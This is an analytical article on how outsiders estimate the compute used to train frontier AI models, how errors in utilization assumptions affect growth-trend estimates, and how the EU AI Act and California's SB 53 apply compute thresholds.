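The mistake in the third row is easy to make. Epoch AI tells analysts to look up the peak for the run's number format and then apply a typical utilization of 30–50%. Following this advice literally for DeepSeek-V3 gives 5.7 to 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1.7 to 2.9 times the counted value. The typical range seems to come mostly from runs in 16-bit formats.

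In NVIDIA's benchmark of Llama 3.1 405B, FP8 training reached about 43% of the FP8 peak, although this was a tuned test of a dense model. Halving the utilization percentage for every FP8 run would therefore also be wrong.

### An undisclosed run

Suppose a developer releases a model without disclosing its size or training data. Reporters have established that the developer trained it on 50,000 to 100,000 H100s for 60 to 100 days. An analyst assumes BF16 precision and an MFU of 25–45%.

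| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of H100s | 50,000 | 100,000 | 2.0 |
| Days | 60 | 100 | 1.7 |
| MFU | 25% | 45% | 1.8 |
| Training compute | 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 6.0 |

MFU contributes a factor of 1.8 to the sixfold range. The chips and the days together contribute a factor of 3.3, so better information about them would narrow the range more than a better value for MFU.

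The sixfold range assumes that all three inputs are at their lowest or highest at once, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that each range is a 90% interval, that the errors are independent, and that the logarithm of each input follows a bell curve. The logarithms of the three ratios then combine like the sides of a right-angled box:

√((ln 2.0)² + (ln 1.67)² + (ln 1.8)²) ≈ 1.04

The 90% interval for training compute spans a factor of about 2.8 (e^1.04), from roughly 0.9 to 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Knowing the MFU exactly would narrow this factor only to 2.4, and knowing the number of chips would narrow it to 2.2. Epoch AI treats uncertain inputs similarly in its cost estimate for xAI's Grok 4, drawing the price of an H100-hour from such a distribution.

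The independence assumption can fail. Larger clusters tend to have lower MFU, which would narrow the range. But if the developer used some of the chips for other work, even the bottom of the range could be too high.

The table leaves out uncertainty about the number format. In NVIDIA's benchmark on 576 H100s, the 405B model trained 59% faster in FP8 than in BF16. If the undisclosed run might have used FP8, the analyst should either raise the upper limit for MFU against the BF16 peak to around 70%, or calculate the FP8 case separately with its own peak and MFU range.

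### When the chips and duration are unknown

Developers of many leading models don't disclose even this much, so analysts first have to estimate the chip-hours. For one OpenAI run, Epoch AI used satellite imagery of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third party's estimate of the cluster. It estimated that training lasted 90 to 165 days, reasoning that it likely began in May and ended in September. That range alone is proportionally as wide as the one for MFU in the example above.

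Sometimes the only information available is the training cost. Dividing it by the price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours, which the hardware method converts to FLOP. At $2 per H100-hour, $30 million buys 15 million hours, which at 40% of the BF16 peak gives 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The price is also uncertain. Epoch AI uses $1.50 to $3, which widens the range by another factor of two. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI estimated between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range.

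When no cost figure is available either, analysts can compare the model with others. Epoch AI started its estimate for Claude Opus 4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier and smaller model that it believed had taken 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It judged that Opus 4 had almost certainly been trained on a larger scale, perhaps comparable to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and settled on 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which it graded "Speculative". This method doesn't use MFU directly, and any error in the estimates for the reference models carries over to the new one.

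Benchmark scores allow a more systematic comparison. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models with known training compute. It then reads off the compute that matches the new model's scores, combines the results from many benchmarks, and tests the fit by leaving out some of the scores. A developer with better data or algorithms gets higher scores from the same compute, so this method overestimates the compute behind its model. Epoch AI reduces this error by fitting the curves to models of similar efficiency. It also warns against using these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, because the estimates already assume that relationship.

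A training run cannot use more chips than its developer has, so the developer's total computing capacity sets an upper limit on the run's compute. The limit is loose because developers also use those chips to serve users and run experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced estimates of the capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models).

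## How the estimates serve trend analysis and legal thresholds

Analysts use compute estimates to measure how fast training runs are growing, and legislators use training compute to decide which models to regulate. A trend fitted to dozens of models can be roughly right even if the individual estimates have large errors, but applying a legal threshold requires determining whether one particular model is above or below it.

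### The growth rate

In *Trends in AI* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020 (90% interval 4–6×), doubling every 5.2 months. The estimate, updated in November 2026, is based on the top five models, whose compute has grown about 10,000-fold. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run.

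Epoch AI's earlier results were similar. It found that training compute had grown 4.4× a year since 2010 for AI models in general, mostly because of higher spending, and 4–5× a year for notable models, frontier models, language models and the top models of leading companies. These results aren't independent, because they draw on the same database and estimation methods.

To fit a growth rate, an analyst plots the logarithm of each model's compute against its release date and draws a straight line. If the errors are unrelated, overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel. The uncertainty they leave in the slope is roughly:

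standard error of slope = spread of the errors ÷ (√number of models × spread of the release dates)

If 30 models were released evenly over six years and each compute estimate were good to within a factor of three, these errors alone would leave a growth rate of 5× a year uncertain between about 4.5× and 5.6×. Even if every estimate could be off by a factor of 30, the range would only be about 3.5× to 7.2×.

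A constant bias in compute estimates does not affect the measured growth rate, but a bias that changes over time does. Suppose analysts assume 40% MFU throughout, while the real value falls from 40% in 2022 to 20% in 2026. Their estimates would be correct in 2022 and double the true value by 2026, which multiplies apparent annual growth by 1.19 (the fourth root of 2). Real growth of 4.2× a year would then look like 5×, and adding more models would not correct the error. Such a drift is plausible, given the low MFU of many recent mixture-of-experts runs, but it would affect only the estimates that rely on an assumed MFU.

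### Anthropic's statement about Claude

There is evidence that recent estimates share a bias. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. The 10²⁶ FLOP figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish.

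Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024. At 5× growth a year, a comparable model two years later would take about 9.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP used less than 2.7 times Llama's compute and at most about a tenth of the extrapolated figure.

That isn't enough to refute Epoch AI's trend. Kaplan wrote "most", so Anthropic's largest models may be well above 10²⁶ FLOP, and so may other companies' models. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4 could still be right, because Anthropic released that model in 2025. But if outsiders have overestimated recent models more than older ones, the fitted growth rate is too high.

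An upper limit on the total can't show which input was wrong. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 series took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and responded to Anthropic's statement by changing several assumptions together:

| Assumption | Old guess | New guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |
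| Number format | FP8 | BF16 |
| Training compute by the six-FLOP rule | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Nesov also lowered the assumed utilization of chips that serve users from 60–70% to about 40%. This assumption matters because Nesov inferred the model's size partly from what Anthropic charges to run it. The new guess fits the disclosure, but many other combinations would too, so the fit is not evidence that analysts had the wrong training MFU.

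### Separating compute from algorithms

Models improve because developers use more compute and because they find better methods. Ritchie (2026) explains in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that if progress comes mostly from compute, the time needed to build chip factories, data centers and power grids limits its speed, whereas progress that comes mostly from better methods could go much faster.

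Because analysts can't observe algorithmic progress directly, they measure how much models have improved, express the improvement as an equivalent increase in compute, and divide by the actual increase. Suppose a year's improvement equals what 30× more compute would have achieved with unchanged methods. If compute grew 5×, algorithms account for the remaining 6×. If it grew only 2.5×, they account for 12×. Overestimating compute growth therefore means underestimating algorithmic progress by the same factor.

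Better measures of capability don't remove this problem. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put models that took different tests on a common scale, without assuming how capability depends on compute. Errors in compute estimates therefore don't affect the scale, but they do affect the rate of algorithmic progress derived from it, which Ho and colleagues estimated at about sixfold a year. Kaplan, who can see Anthropic's real figures, thinks algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities.

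Missing data may be a bigger problem than inaccurate data. Ritchie notes that the estimates can be off by as much as a factor of 30, which matches Epoch AI's lowest confidence grade, and that half the models on an Our World in Data chart have no estimate. Most of these are frontier models, including almost every leading model of the past year. The recent part of the trend is therefore based on few models, which may not be typical.

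Disclosure has worsened. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and others, scores developers out of 100 for what they publish. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

Even perfect disclosure would leave some ambiguity, because some methods help more in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design is worth a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that adopts the design and scales up gets a gain that neither change would have produced alone, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between the two.

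### The EU's thresholds and formula

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text.

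The guidelines aren't binding, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them, with fines from August 2026. In May 2026, its website still listed only the original July 2025 version.

An annex describes two ways to estimate training compute. One is operation counting, with the six-FLOP rule for large dense language models. The other is the hardware method:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak rate of each chip and U the "average percentage of GPU utilisation". The annex doesn't define U further. It could mean MFU, HFU or the busy time that monitoring tools display, and near a threshold the choice can decide the outcome. Take a run whose chips could have done 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at peak speed:

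| Meaning of U | U | Calculated compute | Above 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFU | 36% | 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No |
| HFU, with full recomputation | 48% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |
| Busy time | 90% | 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |

The Commission indirectly chose MFU over HFU by listing "recomputation of activations to save memory" as compute that providers need not count. The chips in this run executed 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the provider may leave out recomputation and report 0.9 × 10²⁵, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold. An engineer who calculated utilization from a hardware counter and didn't know about the exemption would report the model unnecessarily.

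One of the annex's own examples comes close to the lower line. It concerns an image generator that trained for 200,000 hours on A100 chips. The Commission assumes a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s and a utilization of 50%:

200,000 × 3,600 seconds × 300 trillion FLOP/s × 50% = 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP

The Commission rounds this to 10²³. Any utilization below about 46% would put the model under the threshold. At 40%, the default in Epoch AI's 2022 guide for networks other than language models, the result is 0.86 × 10²³. The Commission gives no reason for choosing 50%. The choice does little harm in an example that illustrates the formula, but a provider who used 50% for a large language model would probably overstate its compute.

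Providers must count all operations equally, whatever the number format. An FP8 run that does twice as many FLOP in the same chip-hours as a BF16 run counts as twice as much compute. The rule doesn't specify which peak rate to use for H, so providers must ensure that the utilization U is based on the same rate.

In its operation-counting formula, 6 × P × D, the annex defines P as the total number of parameters, which is right for the dense models it covers. For a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3, the formula would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3.3 × 10²⁴, moving the model from well below the upper threshold to well above it.

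A footnote also contains what looks like a slip. It allows providers to ignore attention if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the context length in tokens. A model with a billion parameters would pass this test with a context of several hundred million tokens. The footnote probably means the model's width. In the 2020 scaling-law paper that the annex cites for the formula, attention takes as many FLOP as the parameters once the context is 12 times the width. (The multiple of eight in *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* rests on a different layer design and a fuller count of attention.)

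The Commission accepts any method if the provider judges the result accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider could therefore honestly report 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model that took 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold. Providers have to document their assumptions and uncertainties, so the Commission can at least see how close a model is to the threshold. A 30% margin is realistic for a developer that has measured its own MFU. It is far stricter than the factor of three that Epoch AI allows for its most reliable grade of estimate.

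### What counts as training

Whichever formula they use, people estimating training compute must also decide which computations to include. Counting only the steps that update the final model's parameters is easy to do consistently, but a developer could then stay under a threshold by moving work elsewhere, for example by having another model write the training data. A broader count prevents this but requires more records and leaves more cases open to dispute.

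The Commission uses the narrow count for the 10²³ FLOP criterion and a broad one for 10²⁵ FLOP. The broad count covers pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data that isn't public, including discarded samples. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Providers may leave out evaluations, failed experiments, separate reward models and synthetic data that anyone can access.

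They may also leave out the training of a parent model used in distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. Suppose a parent with 500 billion active parameters writes 5 trillion tokens for a smaller model. Writing them takes only forward passes, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token:

2 × 500 billion × 5 trillion = 0.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If training the smaller model on this text takes 0.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and it crosses the threshold. If the developer publishes the text, the total falls to 0.6 × 10²⁵ and the same model stays below the threshold. Whether the parent took 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP to train doesn't affect the total, although a better parent would probably produce a better model.

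Reinforcement learning causes a different distortion. Much of its chip time goes to generating text, which uses a small share of the chips' peak rate. For example, a developer might use as many chip-hours for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, with pretraining at 30% utilization. If five sixths of the chips in reinforcement learning generate text at 5% and the rest train at 20%, the average is 7.5%. Reinforcement learning then doubles the chip-hours but adds only 25% to the FLOP. It may improve the model's reasoning by far more than 25%, so two models with the same total FLOP can differ widely in what they can do.

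The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capabilities. It chose the measure because providers can estimate it fairly easily, and it left room to change the approach later.

### The American threshold

California's threshold is ten times higher than the EU's. As passed in 2025, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition doesn't specify whether recomputation counts, so it is unclear whether a run with 0.9 × 10²⁶ model FLOP and full recomputation would exceed the threshold. The Commission has answered this question for the EU, but SB 53 leaves it open.

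New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier-AI laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups these with California's as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, identifies which companies to cover as one of the choices California still faces in implementing its law.

If most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP including post-training, as Kaplan's statement suggests, then most of them fall outside California's definition, even though some were among the most capable models in the world. Anthropic would still have duties under the law if any one of its models exceeded that threshold, but a company that reached the same capabilities without a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP would have none. All of these models could still be above the EU's lower threshold.

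The statement also bears on a dispute over federal law. On November 30, 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP because it could burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks placed the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. According to figures Kaplan gave four days later, most of Anthropic's new models exceed the threshold by less than a factor of ten. A threshold of 10²⁶ would therefore miss most of Anthropic's new models, even though it would seem safely below the frontier by Sacks's estimate.

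Fixed thresholds can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators will have to handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. These forecasts depend on how fast training compute grows, so if analysts have overestimated the compute used in recent runs, fewer models will exceed the threshold than forecast. Raising the threshold keeps the number manageable, but it also exempts more models that reach dangerous capabilities through better algorithms.

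### Checking a declared figure

A regulator that doubts a company's figure could compare it with readings from the chips' hardware counters. When Pedersen and colleagues examined a mixture-of-experts job at NVIDIA, these counters showed that its MFU had been overstated.

In the same job, the counters read 26% while the corrected MFU was 18%, so a regulator who multiplied the counter reading by chips, time and peak rate would have overestimated the total by 44%. Counters record recomputation and other extra work that EU providers may leave out. To check a declared figure near a threshold, a regulator would also need to know how the software ran the model. These tests took place inside a company that wanted accurate numbers, so they don't show how well the check would work on a company trying to hide a run.

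In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its computing work in GPU-hours, along with the type of chip, the model and the purpose, and that auditors check the logs. They consider the basic version too easy to evade but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company is determined to cheat. Counting GPU-hours avoids having to measure utilization and suits their aim of seeing how much of its capacity a company devotes to improving its models. However, applying a legal threshold in FLOP would still require an MFU to convert the hours.

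Hidden training runs are harder to assess because there are no logs to audit. At 40% MFU in BF16, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, or about 32,500 chips for 90 days. backslashN argues that if frontier models need no more than this, international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters are at risk of failing, because unmonitored clusters could soon be big enough. Nesov answers that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's stronger model Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that methods found since then have cut the requirement to a third, or about 10²⁶ FLOP.
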